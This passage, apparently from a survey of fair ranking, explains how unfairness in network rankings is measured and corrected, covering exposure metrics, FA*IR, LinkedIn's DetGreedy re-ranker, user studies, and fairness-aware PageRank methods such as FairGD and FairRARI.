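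$$\text{unfairness} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|A_i - R_i\right|$$

where $A_i$ is person *i*'s accumulated attention and $R_i$ their accumulated relevance. To see how this works, take two equally relevant people and express both quantities as shares of the total. With the logarithmic discount, whoever is first gets 61% of the attention and the other gets 39%, so the unfairness is 0.11 + 0.11, or about 0.23 before rounding. If they swap places in the next ranking, each ends up with half of the attention, and the unfairness is zero.

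If attention is proportional to relevance for every individual, it is also proportional for every group. But the total unfairness doesn't show who bears whatever unfairness remains. One person who is short of attention by 0.2 adds as much to the total as ten people who are each short by 0.02.

All of these measures need a value for merit, and in practice that value is the system's own estimate of relevance. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) notes this in a comparison of several of them. Singh and Joachims mention that a 0.03 gap in relevance could arise because 3% of employers are biased against women. Making exposure proportional to relevance would then build that bias into the standard.

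The problem is worse for network rankings if the measure of merit is based on ties. In the growth model with *h* = 0.8, the 20% minority has 16.2% of all ties, so making attention proportional to degree would give it 16.2% of the attention. That is probably more than it would get from an ordinary ranking by degree, where its members are mostly missing from the top, but this allocation treats the whole effect of homophily on the number of ties as a difference in merit. Biega and colleagues recommend equal attention for everyone, whatever their estimated relevance, when one suspects that the ranking is biased and can't confidently correct for the bias.

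### Problems with the measures themselves

Several reviews have found that researchers often adopt these measures without checking how they behave. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) tested 11 measures of fairness between groups against 13 desirable properties and found that most had only a few.

Rampisela (2026), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, found further flaws in fairness measures for recommenders. Sometimes no ranking can achieve a measure's best or worst score. In a list of one man and one woman, for instance, the ratio of the woman's exposure to the man's is either 0.63 or 1.58, never 1, which would mean equal exposure, so 0.63 is not evidence of bias. Other measures are undefined for some inputs because they divide by zero, and one measure can rate every possible set of recommendations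 as fair. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) warns that when a measure's scores all fall in a narrow range near the fair end, an unfair system looks extremely fair.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, argue that any single score for exposure hides a choice about whose exposure matters most. They recommend the generalised entropy index, a family of inequality measures from economics:

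$$GE(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n\,\alpha(\alpha-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(\frac{x_i}{\mu}\right)^{\alpha}-1\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is person *i*'s exposure and μ is the average. A low α gives more weight to people with very little exposure, and a high α to people with a great deal. (At α = 0 and α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, its limiting values apply.)

Suppose one recommender gives five people exposures of 2, 12, 12, 12 and 12, and another gives them 8, 8, 8, 8 and 18. Both have a Gini coefficient of 0.16. At α = 0, the first is almost three times as unequal as the second, because it leaves one person with a fifth of the average. At α = 3, the second is 1.5 times as unequal as the first, because one person has nearly double the average. Li and colleagues found several reversals of this kind when they compared real methods on three datasets.

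The index is also the exact sum of inequality between groups and inequality within them. Li and colleagues report that methods with similar totals can differ greatly in how the total splits between these two parts, so two systems that look equally unfair may need different remedies. In the original ten-person list, at α = 2, only about 12% of the inequality in exposure is between the minority and the majority. Even if the two groups had equal mean exposure, the person in first place would still have about three and a half times as much exposure as the person in tenth.

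## Correcting the ranked list

A website can correct a ranking by reordering the list just before showing it, without changing the network or the score. This is usually the easiest correction to add to an existing system, because it works with any score. The methods differ mainly in how closely the list must match a target. Their most basic shared weakness is that they don't change the ties behind the gap.

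### Separate cut-offs for each group

In the growth model with a 20% minority, *h* = 0.8 and ten ties per newcomer, the top 10% of people have about 31 ties or more. This group includes 11% of the majority but only 5% of the minority. Selecting the top 10% of each group would require cut-offs of about 24 ties for the minority and 33 for the majority.

In a network of 5,000 people, the change would raise the minority's places on the 500-person list from about 50 to 100. The 50 minority members who join the list have between 24 and 31 ties. The 50 majority members who lose their places have between 31 and 33, so they just miss the majority's new cut-off.

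The two cut-offs move further apart towards the top of the list because the groups' degrees grow at different rates. For the top 1%, the cut-offs are about 58 and 111. A fixed bonus or multiplier applied to every minority member's score would therefore be too large at some depths or too small at others. A simpler method is to rank people within their own group and merge the two lists by percentile. This gives the right cut-offs at every depth and doesn't need the model.

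The model is still useful for deciding how much to correct. Karimi and colleagues suggest measuring a network's homophily and using it to calculate the correction. Their method would remove only the part of the gap that the model predicts from homophily and preferential attachment, whereas merging by percentile removes the whole gap, whatever caused it. Someone who accepts the merit objection might prefer the first method.

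### FA\*IR

A short list can depart from proportional representation by chance. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that changes the ranking only when chance is unlikely to explain the departure. The user chooses a minimum proportion *p* for the protected group, which might come from a law or a voluntary commitment. In Spain, for example, women must make up at least 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts.

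The algorithm tests every prefix of the list, meaning the first place, the first two, the first three and so on. It compares the number of minority members with what a biased coin would produce if it gave each place to the minority with probability *p*. A prefix of *k* places with *x* minority members passes if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{k}{i}p^i(1-p)^{k-i} > \alpha$$

The left side is the probability that the coin would produce *x* minority members or fewer. The significance level α sets how unlikely a shortfall has to be before the test rejects it.

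With *p* = 0.3 and α = 0.1, an all-majority top six passes because the chance of no minority members in six places is 0.7⁶, or 11.8%. For seven places the chance is 8.2%, which is below α, so the test requires one minority member by rank 7. One is still enough at rank 10, where the chance of one or none is 14.9%. The test requires a second by rank 12.

FA\*IR builds the list by sorting the minority and the majority into separate queues, each in order of score. If the test requires another minority member at a given place, FA\*IR takes the first person in the minority queue. Otherwise, it takes the higher-scoring of the two people at the front of the queues. Suppose the best minority candidate ranks 15th by score. The first six places stay the same, that candidate moves up to seventh, and the people who were seventh to ninth move down one place. The person who was tenth drops out of the top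 ten. Zehlike and colleagues prove that, among lists that pass the test and keep each group in order of score, none does better on their measures of lost quality.

The test can be lenient. In January 2017, a search for economists on XING, a job site used mainly in German-speaking countries, returned a woman followed by nine men, although women were 27% of the top 40. This list passes unchanged with a target of 30% women, but fails with a target of 40% because the test then requires two women by rank 9.

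Each prefix is tested, so a fair list is more likely to fail somewhere as it gets longer. A list produced by the 30% coin fails somewhere in its first ten places 8% of the time, and somewhere in its first 12 places 12% of the time. Zehlike and colleagues therefore calculate a stricter significance level for the individual tests, which brings the overall risk of failing a fair list back to 10%. For a list of 100 with a 30% target, that level is 0.022.

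At that level, the test doesn't require a minority member until rank 11, so a top ten with none would pass. This is statistically reasonable, but it gives the minority less protection on the first page of a long list than on the first page of a short one, even if readers never look further.

### Equal exposure through randomised rankings

Singh and Joachims constrain exposure instead of counting places. In their example of three men and three women, no single order can give both groups equal exposure. Whichever group has first place gets more than half, even if its other two members come last. They therefore show different orders to different users, so that the groups' exposure is equal on average.

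Searching through every possible mixture of orders would be hopeless, but it is enough to choose the probability $P_{ij}$ that person *i* appears in place *j*. If $u_i$ is the person's relevance and $v_j$ the exposure of the place, the problem is to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i,j} u_i P_{ij} v_j$$

Each person's probabilities must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities for each place. Requiring equal mean exposure for the two groups adds one more equation. Everything here is linear in the probabilities, so standard linear programming software can find the best solution.

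A second step turns the table of probabilities into lists. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that any such table is a weighted mixture of ordinary rankings. For the six applicants, one best solution chooses between two lists with equal probability. Both alternate between men and women, with each group in order of relevance, but one starts with a man and the other with a woman. The same programme can include other constraints, such as exposure in proportion to relevance.

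The method guarantees fairness only on average. Singh and Joachims recommend showing a user the same order whenever they repeat a search, so one employer might always see the list that starts with a man. If only one employer is hiring, one group still gets less exposure, even though each had a fair chance beforehand.

Computing time is also a problem. With 1,000 candidates, there are a million probabilities, and the mixture could contain nearly a million rankings. Newer methods reduce this work. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) adapts the programme to lists that show only the first *k* places, so a top ten would need only 10,000 probabilities. *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (2024) describes a decomposition that needs no more rankings than there are candidates.

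### LinkedIn's re-ranker

LinkedIn found that its matching algorithms were referring more men than women for open jobs. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021), the algorithms ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to apply or to answer a recruiter, and men tended to seek new jobs more aggressively. The gap came at least partly from this difference in behaviour, so it is not evidence that network position held women back, but a re-ranker works the same way whatever the cause.

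*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a method for correcting ranked lists that LinkedIn built for Recruiter, its search tool for employers. For each search, the target is the gender mix of all the candidates who meet the recruiter's criteria. If a group's target share is *p*, the number of its members in the first *k* places must stay between *pk* rounded down and *pk* rounded up.

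The algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, DetGreedy takes that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group that hasn't reached its maximum. DetGreedy is much stricter than FA\*IR, as the table shows for a target of 30%.

| Rule | First minority member required by rank | Second | Third | Minimum in the top 100 |
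|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA\*IR, α = 0.1, no adjustment | 7 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| FA\*IR, adjusted for a list of 100 | 11 | 17 | 22 | 21 |
| DetGreedy | 4 | 7 | 10 | 30 |

DetGreedy always meets its minimums with two or three groups. With four or more, it can fail to meet them because two groups may both be due for the same place. That could happen if LinkedIn balanced combinations of gender and age. Geyik and colleagues offer another algorithm that always meets the minimums, though in simulations its lists had somewhat lower scores.

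In 2018, LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users and showed re-ranked results to a random half. The share of searches that met the minimum for each gender at every rank rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100, the more under-represented gender typically had about 77% of its target share without re-ranking and 99% with it. Re-ranking did not significantly change how many messages recruiters sent or how many got positive replies. LinkedIn then extended it to all Recruiter users.

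The test shows that re-ranking worked as designed and did not put recruiters off. Geyik and colleagues do not report whether women received more messages or more jobs, which matters more to the candidates.

### What is known of its later use

LinkedIn announced the feature in November 2018 (Recruiter, *LinkedIn launches gender diversity insights in products*, 2018). In 2022 it added "Diversity Nudges", which Fortune (2022) described as a prompt for recruiters during a search. The nudges show when a group is under-represented in the results and suggest broader search criteria, which the recruiter decides whether to use.

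By 2023, LinkedIn distinguished more sharply between its models and its products. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) set "equal treatment" as the default for models, meaning that candidates with the same score should be equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. They treat re-ranking as a separate product decision and acknowledge that equal treatment alone may only preserve the status quo.

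Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) later published the first independent audit of the search tool, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. They ran the same searches on five consecutive days and inferred candidates' gender and race. In many searches, minority groups were under-represented near the top of the list. Some groups' positions also changed more from day to day, so candidates from those groups could miss out on a job if they had disappeared from the list by the time a recruiter returned to it.

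This does not show that LinkedIn has abandoned re-ranking. Behzad and colleagues caution that the published descriptions of its system are several years old and that the system may have changed. They also argue that some early shortfalls may be impossible to remove.

Rounding is one reason a list can meet DetGreedy's rule and still give a group less than its share of exposure. Suppose women are 20% of the candidates for a job and have lower scores. DetGreedy will put them in places 5, 10, 15 and so on, the latest its rule allows. Women never appear in the top four, and they get about 15% of the exposure in the top ten. A group that makes up 3% of the candidates could be missing from the first page of 25. Randomised rankings could even this out across searches, but Geyik and colleagues judged the linear programme that produces them too slow for live search.

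A website may also want to combine several rankings, such as one by degree and one by PageRank. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for the fair top-*k* list that agrees best with all of them. For a complete ranking, the disagreement is only guaranteed to be at most twice the minimum.

### The need for group labels

All of these methods require data on who belongs to which group. LinkedIn inferred gender for its re-ranker and has since invited members to state their demographic details. It lacks accurate data for many other groups.

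Even a small share of wrong group labels can do a lot of damage in re-ranking. In the growth-model example, if the labels are wrong for one in ten people in each group, separate cut-offs based on them raise the minority's share of the top 10% from 10% to only about 15%, and its share of the top 1% from 5% to about 10%. Majority members mislabelled as minority have more ties on average than real minority members, so they tend to rank near the top of the minority list. In the top 1%, they take almost two thirds of the places meant for the minority. An audit that used the same labels would miss the problem, because the ranking would appear perfectly proportional.

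Behzad and colleagues cite a method by Mehrotra and Celis that accounts for labelling errors when it builds the list. The method can improve the balance between groups, but no method can determine which of two people with the same recorded data is mislabelled.

### Legal risk

Re-ranking can place one candidate above another because of gender, which anti-discrimination law usually forbids. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment-related tests, or otherwise altering the results on that basis. The separate cut-offs described above closely resemble this banned practice, though it is unclear whether a list of search results counts as a test.

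Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues write that there are no clear legal and policy processes for corrections that use demographic data. Under its framework, LinkedIn therefore looks first for the cause of a gap in a model's predictions, then for remedies that don't use group membership, such as better training data. The framework allows demographic data only as a last resort, and only if the benefits outweigh the risks.

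A re-ranker that matches the pool of qualified candidates arguably sets no quota of its own. If 20 of 100 qualified candidates are women, it spreads those 20 through the pages of results without adding more. This is easier to defend than raising their share to 50%, but it still uses gender to decide the order. In other settings the law requires a minimum share, as with Spain's electoral candidate lists, and FA\*IR can use that minimum as its target.

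### Loss of usefulness

Moving lower-scoring people up a list makes the ranking worse as measured by those scores. How much worse depends on the gap in relevance between the groups, as Singh and Joachims's example of six applicants showed.

LinkedIn's live test is the best evidence that the loss can be negligible in practice, because it measured how people responded instead of relying on the score. But LinkedIn drew every candidate from a pool that already met the recruiter's criteria, so a website that set its target from the general population would risk a larger loss. Where homophily has lowered the minority's scores, part of the measured loss isn't real, because the score was a poor guide.

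### What users do with a fairer list

People who use a re-ranked list can still pass over the candidates who were moved up. For *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) recruited 1,079 online workers to act as employers. Each saw lists of seven men and three women, based on real profiles from the freelancing site TaskRabbit, and picked four people in order of preference for each of three jobs. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see TaskRabbit's order, a random order or DetGreedy's order.

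| Job | Women among first choices: TaskRabbit's order | Random order | DetGreedy | Women among all four choices: TaskRabbit's order | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking raised women's share of first choices to close to 30%, which was their share of each list. It changed the full set of four choices much less. A random order also produced more than half of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from removing TaskRabbit's order. When the researchers swapped the genders on the profiles, men, now the minority, gained too.

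The effect of re-ranking depended heavily on the candidates' profiles. In a set where the women had completed far fewer tasks than the men, DetGreedy raised women's share of first choices for moving assistance from 5% to only 12%. In a set where the women's records were at least as good as the men's, it raised their share from 25% to 61%. If women have short records because few people hired them in the past, re-ranking can bring them to an employer's attention but can't supply the missing experience.

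Sühr and colleagues conclude that re-ranking is less effective where employers have a persistent gender preference. Participants were less inclined to choose women for moving jobs, even after accounting for their profiles and rank. Yet women gained the most first choices from re-ranking in those jobs, probably because they started so far behind. The participants were not real employers, and they had read in the instructions that the ranking reflected candidates' chances of being hired and doing the job well. Experienced recruiters might pay less attention to the order.

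### Why the gap can return

If a website stops re-ranking, the old gap reappears at once because the scores haven't changed. Supporters of re-ranking can argue that greater visibility will bring the minority new ties, eventually making the correction unnecessary. Whether that happens depends on how people respond to the re-ranked list.

Suppose the website in the growth-model example corrects its suggestions of whom to follow, so that the minority, which makes up 20% of users, receives 20% of the suggestions. If users accept suggestions from the other group a quarter as often as those from their own, the minority receives only 10.5% of the new follows. That is more than the 6.6% it would get from uncorrected friend-of-friend suggestions, but less than the 12.4% of follows it already has. Equal exposure would therefore slow the decline in the minority's share without reversing it. To receive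 20% of the new follows, the minority would need about 35% of the suggestions, which few definitions of fair exposure would allow.

Research on long-term effects is mixed. According to Behzad and colleagues, *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* found that common corrections to exposure can look fair overall while the minority's networks fall further behind. They also cite a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues, in which differences in visibility on social recommendation networks tended to shrink over time, and a 2025 study by Davis and colleagues, in which predictive models that started out fair became less so. A website that re-ranks its lists would need to track new ties as well as list positions, because a list can stay proportional while the network becomes more unequal.

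## Correcting the score: fair versions of PageRank

A correction to the PageRank score carries over to every list or recommender that uses it, while a re-ranker corrects one list at a time. The usual requirement is φ-fairness, meaning the protected group receives a chosen fraction φ of the total PageRank.

PageRank depends on where the walker restarts and on how likely it is to follow each tie. A designer can change either one or adjust the scores directly. Unlike some other methods, these three approaches don't add or remove ties.

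### Changing where the walker restarts

Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-Aware Link Analysis*, an early version of *Fairness-Aware PageRank*, describe a method that changes only the restarts. In the growth model with a 20% minority and *h* = 0.8, standard PageRank gives the minority 20% of the restarts and about 10.4% of the score. If it gets a fraction *r* of the restarts instead, its share of PageRank, *s*, satisfies

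$$s = 0.85\,\big[\,0.436\,s + 0.046\,(1-s)\,\big] + 0.15\,r$$

To bring the minority up to 20% of the PageRank, the walker would have to make 63% of its restarts at minority members. Even if every restart went to the minority, its share would be only 28%, so it could not reach a target of 30%. With no restarts, the minority would have 5.9%.

Every network has such limits. For any set of restart probabilities, PageRank is the average of the PageRanks produced by always restarting at one person, weighted by those probabilities. The protected group's share therefore can't be higher than the highest share it gets when the walk always restarts at one person, or lower than the lowest. Some set of restart probabilities gives the group its target share φ if and only if always restarting at at least one person gives it φ or more, and always restarting at at least one person gives it φ or less. In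 real networks the range is usually wider than in this example, because some people follow mostly minority members.

The range also widens with homophily. If people have no preference between groups, 20% of everyone's follows go to the minority, and changing the restarts can move the minority's share of PageRank only between 17% and 32%. With complete homophily, the walker never leaves the group in which it restarted, so any share is possible.

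When many sets of restart probabilities reach the target, the method picks the one with the lowest "utility loss", the sum of the squared differences between the new and original scores. This is a convex optimisation problem, so standard software can find the best set.

The loss can rise sharply near the edge of the range. In the network of computer scientists, where women had 16% of the PageRank, the restart method came close to the lowest possible loss for targets up to 30%, but the loss jumped for targets of 40% or more. Very few authors' own walks gave women more than 40% of the score, so the method had to put nearly all the restarts on those authors.

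### Making every node split its score fairly

The second method of Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues changes how each node distributes its score. Suppose a node has five outgoing ties, one to a protected node and four to others, and φ is 0.5. Standard PageRank sends a fifth of the node's score along each tie, so the protected group gets only 20% of it. The method has two ways to raise this share to 50%.

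| Version | To the protected neighbour | To each of the four others | To protected nodes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PageRank | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood version | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Residual version | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The neighbourhood version gives the whole protected half to the one protected neighbour. The residual version gives all five neighbours equal shares. The four unprotected neighbours must get half of the score in total, so each gets 1/8. The protected neighbour also gets 1/8, and the remaining 3/8 goes to protected nodes elsewhere in the network. A walker at this node would follow one of its ties with probability 5/8 and jump to a protected node with probability 3/8.

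For a node with *a* protected neighbours and *b* others, where the protected share is too low, each neighbour gets $(1-\varphi)/b$ and the amount left over is

$$\delta = \varphi - \frac{(1-\varphi)\,a}{b}$$

The designer can divide this remainder among protected nodes equally, in proportion to their original PageRank, or in whatever way keeps the loss lowest. Finding the division with the lowest loss is not a convex problem, so Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues used a random search, which in many cases came close to the lowest possible loss. All three options have the drawback that, if a tie stands for an endorsement, the residual version passes part of a node's endorsement to people it never endorsed.

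In both versions, the protected group also gets a fraction φ of the restarts. It is then easy to prove that fairness at each node produces fairness overall. All the scores add up to 1, and every node sends a fraction φ of its score to the protected group, whichever group the node itself belongs to. The ties therefore bring the group 0.85φ in total and the restarts bring it 0.15φ:

$$s = 0.85\,\varphi\,\big[\,s + (1-s)\,\big] + 0.15\,\varphi = \varphi$$

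In standard PageRank, the two rates in the bracket differ (0.436 and 0.046 in the growth-model example), so the result depends on which group already holds the score. Here the two rates are equal, and the protected group has its target share after every update, not only at the end.

### Fairness from each node's point of view

The network of political books shows why one might want fairness at every node. Each side's total PageRank was almost exactly proportional to its share of the books, but walks that always restarted at one book mostly stayed on that book's side. The restart method can't change this, because it doesn't alter how the walker moves from any given book.

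Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues define a stricter standard, "universal personalised fairness". For every node, a walk that always restarts there must give the protected group a fraction φ of the score, not counting the restarts. They prove that a version of PageRank meets this standard if and only if every node splits its score fairly.

One direction of the proof is the argument above, applied to a walk with a single restart point. For the other, suppose every node's walk is fair. The protected group's share is then 0.85φ for a walk from an unprotected node and 0.85φ + 0.15 for a walk from a protected one, since the restarts now count. Take an unprotected node that sends a fraction *q* of its score to protected nodes. Its walk takes a step and then continues from wherever it lands, so

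$$0.85\,\varphi = 0.85\,\big[\,0.85\,\varphi + 0.15\,q\,\big]$$

This holds only if *q* = φ. The same calculation works for a protected node.

Universal fairness requires large changes to scores in a segregated network. If a left-wing book has nine left-wing neighbours and one right-wing neighbour, the neighbourhood version at φ = 0.5 gives the right-wing neighbour half of the book's score, nine times as much as each left-wing neighbour gets. Scores therefore rise steeply for books that connect the two sides. On this network the neighbourhood version had a high utility loss, while the restart method came close to the minimum. But the restart method only had to move the left's total from 46% to 50%, and each book's walk stayed as one-sided as before.

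Whether the stricter standard is worth its drawbacks depends on the use. A single public ranking of scholars needs only the total to be fair. The stricter standard matters more for a recommender that runs a separate walk for each user, though a user who has deliberately chosen one group may not want half of the suggestions to come from the other.

### Reweighting existing ties

Wang, Zhou and Gionis (2026), in *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting*, object to changing the restarts at all, because restarts are a setting of the formula, not part of the network. They point out that anyone who could change both where and how often the walker restarts could meet every target exactly by making it restart at every step, but the ties would then have no influence on the ranking. In a personalised recommender, the restart point represents the user's interests, so moving it would defeat the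 purpose of personalisation.

Their method changes only how much of a node's score goes along each of its existing ties. A social network could do something similar by showing users more posts from some of the accounts they follow and fewer from others. For *K* groups with targets $\varphi_k$ and actual shares $s_k$, the method tries to minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k-\varphi_k)^2$$

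The method starts from the original weights and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce *L*. The effect of a tie from *i* to *j* on a group's share depends on how much PageRank *i* has and how often a walk starting at *j* visits the group. The method therefore makes its largest changes at prominent nodes. After each change, it adjusts the weights so that none is negative and each node's weights add up to 1.

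This procedure, called FairGD, finds a solution that no small change can improve, though a larger change might. The target may also be unreachable. If restarts are equally likely everywhere, a 20% minority always gets at least 3% of the PageRank from restarts alone, and can never have more than 88% in total. In practice the limits are tighter because people can shift weight only towards those they already follow.

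In the growth-model example, minority members send 43.6% of their score to their own group. If that stays the same, majority members would have to send the minority 14% of their score, instead of 4.6%, for the minority to hold 20% of the PageRank. But if each person follows ten others, about 62% of majority members follow nobody in the minority and can't contribute. The other 38% would have to send the minority about 37% of their score, up from an average of 12%. A correction that looks mild on average can therefore require a large change from the majority members who have ties to both groups.

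FairGD can reduce a tie's weight to zero, which for PageRank amounts to deleting the tie, although Wang and colleagues describe the network's ties as unchanged. They show this with a karate club whose 34 members split into two factions of 17. The first faction had 52% of the PageRank and the second had 48%, and the targets were 10% and 90%. Of all the methods tested, FairGD came closest to the targets, but it removed a large proportion of the ties within the first faction.

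They also offer a restricted version that limits how far each weight can move. Under the tighter of their two limits, a weight can change by 10% of its value plus 0.1, so a tie that carries 20% of a node's score could fall to 8% or rise to 32%. A tie can still disappear if it carries 11% or less, as every tie does when someone follows nine or more people equally.

Another variant, AdaptGD, comes closer to universal personalised fairness. It runs a separate walk for each group, restarting only in that group, and is designed to bring all the walks near the targets. This would reveal the imbalance in the books network, which the total does not show.

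Wang and colleagues compared these methods on five networks with the locally fair versions of PageRank and with two older methods, FairWalk and CrossWalk, which adjust the weights by rules of thumb. FairGD generally came at least as close to the targets as the others, with smaller changes to the weights. The locally fair versions met the targets almost exactly on the networks with two groups, but changed the weights far more. On a network of 2,269 news articles, all methods were almost perfectly fair, except that the restricted versions of FairGD fell short of targets above 50%.

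The effect on the order within each group is less clear. On the news articles, the correlation between the old and new order within groups was 0.88 or higher for FairGD, compared with about 0.8 for the older methods. It was 0.44 to 0.59 on the political blogs and about 0.2 on Slashdot, a technology news site. On the books and the Twitter users, it was close to zero for every method.

A correlation near zero means that the new order within a group is almost unrelated to the old one. This is hard to explain, at least on Twitter, where one group had 42% of the PageRank and one of the targets tested was 40%. Such a small change should leave most people in roughly the same position. The low correlations may therefore come from how the researchers calculated or compared the scores, so they are weak evidence about the methods.

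### Adjusting the scores directly

The simplest correction changes the finished PageRank scores as little as possible. To raise a group's total, it adds the same amount to every member's score and subtracts the same amount from everyone else's. If a score would fall below zero, it is set to zero and the others in that group lose more. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues used this post-processing as a benchmark, because no φ-fair version of PageRank can have a lower utility loss.

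This explains the zero scores in the example from Kariotakis and Konar, where the left-wing books went from 47% of the total score to 90%. Each of the 43 left-wing books gains one percentage point. The 49 right-wing books would each have to lose nearly 0.9 points, but they average about 1.1 points, and many have less. Post-processing therefore leaves 37 of them with a score of zero, and the other 12 share the remaining 10%.

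Their own method, FairRARI, adjusts the scores during the calculation instead of after it. It alternates between an ordinary PageRank update and a projection, which replaces the scores with the nearest set that meets the fairness requirement. For φ-fairness, the projection shifts all the scores in a group by the same amount and sets any that would fall below zero to zero. If a group's three members have scores of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 after an update and the group's target total is 0.04, the projection subtracts 0.02 from each, which leaves them with 0.03, 0.01 and 0.

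The projection is as crude as post-processing, but the next PageRank update passes scores along the ties again, so the final scores reflect the network. Once the scores stop changing, each node's score equals what it receives through its ties, plus its restart amount, plus or minus a fixed amount for its group. As long as nobody is at zero, FairRARI therefore has the same effect as changing the restarts, with equal treatment inside each group. It can raise a group's share further than the restart method can, because it can also take score away from other nodes. In the growth-model example, a target of 30% would give the minority about 108% of the restart score and subtract the extra 8% from the majority.

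A rough calculation suggests why FairRARI left none of the books with a score of zero. About 97% of each side's ties stay on that side, so giving left-wing books all the restarts would raise their share of the total score to around 86%. Raising it to 90% requires subtracting only about 0.016 percentage points from each right-wing book at each update, and these books end up with an average of 0.2 points each.

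A stronger target or a less segregated network could still push some scores to zero. Kariotakis and Konar therefore propose a minimum score for chosen members of a group, either alone or together with a target for the group's total. For example, if the 49 right-wing books share 10% of the score, the minimum can be at most 10%/49, or about 0.2% of the total score, and at that level all of them would have equal scores. Setting the minimum at half that level would divide half of the group's score equally, and the rest would depend on the ties.

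They base the minimum on John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the worst off. In one set of experiments, the minimum covered every member of a group. But when they combined it with a target for the total, they applied it only to the best-connected 1% of one group and reserved a quarter of the network's entire score for them. That tests whether the calculation can handle both requirements, but not how well the combination protects people at the bottom.

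### How the methods compare

| Method | What it changes | Does it reach the target? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart method | Where the walker restarts | Only within limits set by the network | Can put most restarts on a few nodes |
| Locally fair PageRank | How each node splits its score, and the restarts | Always | Large changes in homophilous networks |
| FairGD | The weights of existing ties | Not always | Can remove ties; may miss the best solution |
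| FairRARI | The scores, after each update | Always | Can take score away from a whole group |
| Post-processing | The final scores | Always | Ignores the ties; can leave many at zero |

Kariotakis and Konar compared FairRARI with the restart and locally fair methods on 16 networks with two groups, and ran it on six more with four groups. They measured how much of the total score each method moved between nodes. Raising a group's share of the score from 47% to 90% requires moving at least 43% of the total, and FairRARI usually moved little more than the minimum. It also kept the ranking closer to the original in most cases. It took at most 10% longer than ordinary PageRank, while the older methods sometimes took more than 50 times as long, though Kariotakis and Konar acknowledge that this may be partly due to how those methods were programmed.

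Kariotakis and Konar's comparison probably makes the restart method look worse than it is. When the target equals the group's original share, the usual restarts already meet it, so the restart method should change nothing. Yet they report that even then the earlier methods typically moved about half of the score. That could be true of the locally fair versions, but for the restart method it would indicate a faulty run. For moderate targets, the restart method can also choose FairRARI's solution, so it can't do worse than FairRARI as measured by squared differences.

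They left out FairGD and AdaptGD because both missed the targets by too much in their tests. They report that both methods missed by exactly as much as FairWalk and CrossWalk on every two-group network except the blogs. Four different algorithms are unlikely to miss by identical amounts, and Wang and colleagues found clear differences between them on some of the same data, so it is uncertain how close FairGD gets to its targets.

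The proofs of two of FairRARI's guarantees also have gaps. Kariotakis and Konar present its result as the best possible compromise between fairness and PageRank's own objective. Their proof divides each term of a sum by a number below 1 and assumes that the sum can only grow, but some terms can be negative, so the sum may shrink. The proof that the scores always settle down assumes that a PageRank update brings any two sets of scores closer together in ordinary distance, which can fail when many nodes point to the same one. The method may still work well in practice, as it did in the experiments.

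### A fair total and the top ten

Making women's share of the total PageRank proportional to their numbers would hardly have helped the women missing from the top of the computer scientists' ranking. Their share would only have to rise from 16% to 17%. Spread equally over some 2,200 women, that extra percentage point would raise each woman's score by about 6% of an average author's score, far too little to bring anyone into the top ten.

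Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues instead set a target of 30%, almost twice women's share of the authors. With the restart method, the first seven places stayed the same, and the highest-ranked woman moved from 22nd to eighth, making her the only woman in the top ten. The neighbourhood version put five women in the top ten, including one who rose from 38th to third. Both rankings gave women exactly 30% of the total score, so the total is a very poor guide to who appears on the first page.

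The neighbourhood version probably helps prominent women more because it redistributes score through co-authorship ties. An author with nine male co-authors and one female co-author has to pass 30% of their score to her, so women who work with many highly ranked men gain the most. The restart method doesn't favour these women in the same way, because it minimizes a loss that squares each change in score, which heavily penalizes large changes near the top.

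A designer who cares about the top of the ranking could apply the requirement to a chosen set of people instead of the whole network. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues call this targeted fairness and tried it on authors from two computer science conferences. The set must include members of both groups. Targeting the original top ten would have been useless here, because it included no women who could receive the score.

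Kariotakis and Konar checked the top of the list in another way, by calculating each group's share of the score held by the top 1%, 2% and so on. FairRARI generally stayed near the target at these cutoffs, while the older methods often overshot or undershot it. This is encouraging, but the check measures each group's share of the score, not how many places it holds. A top ten with only one woman could still come close to the target for women if her score were high enough.

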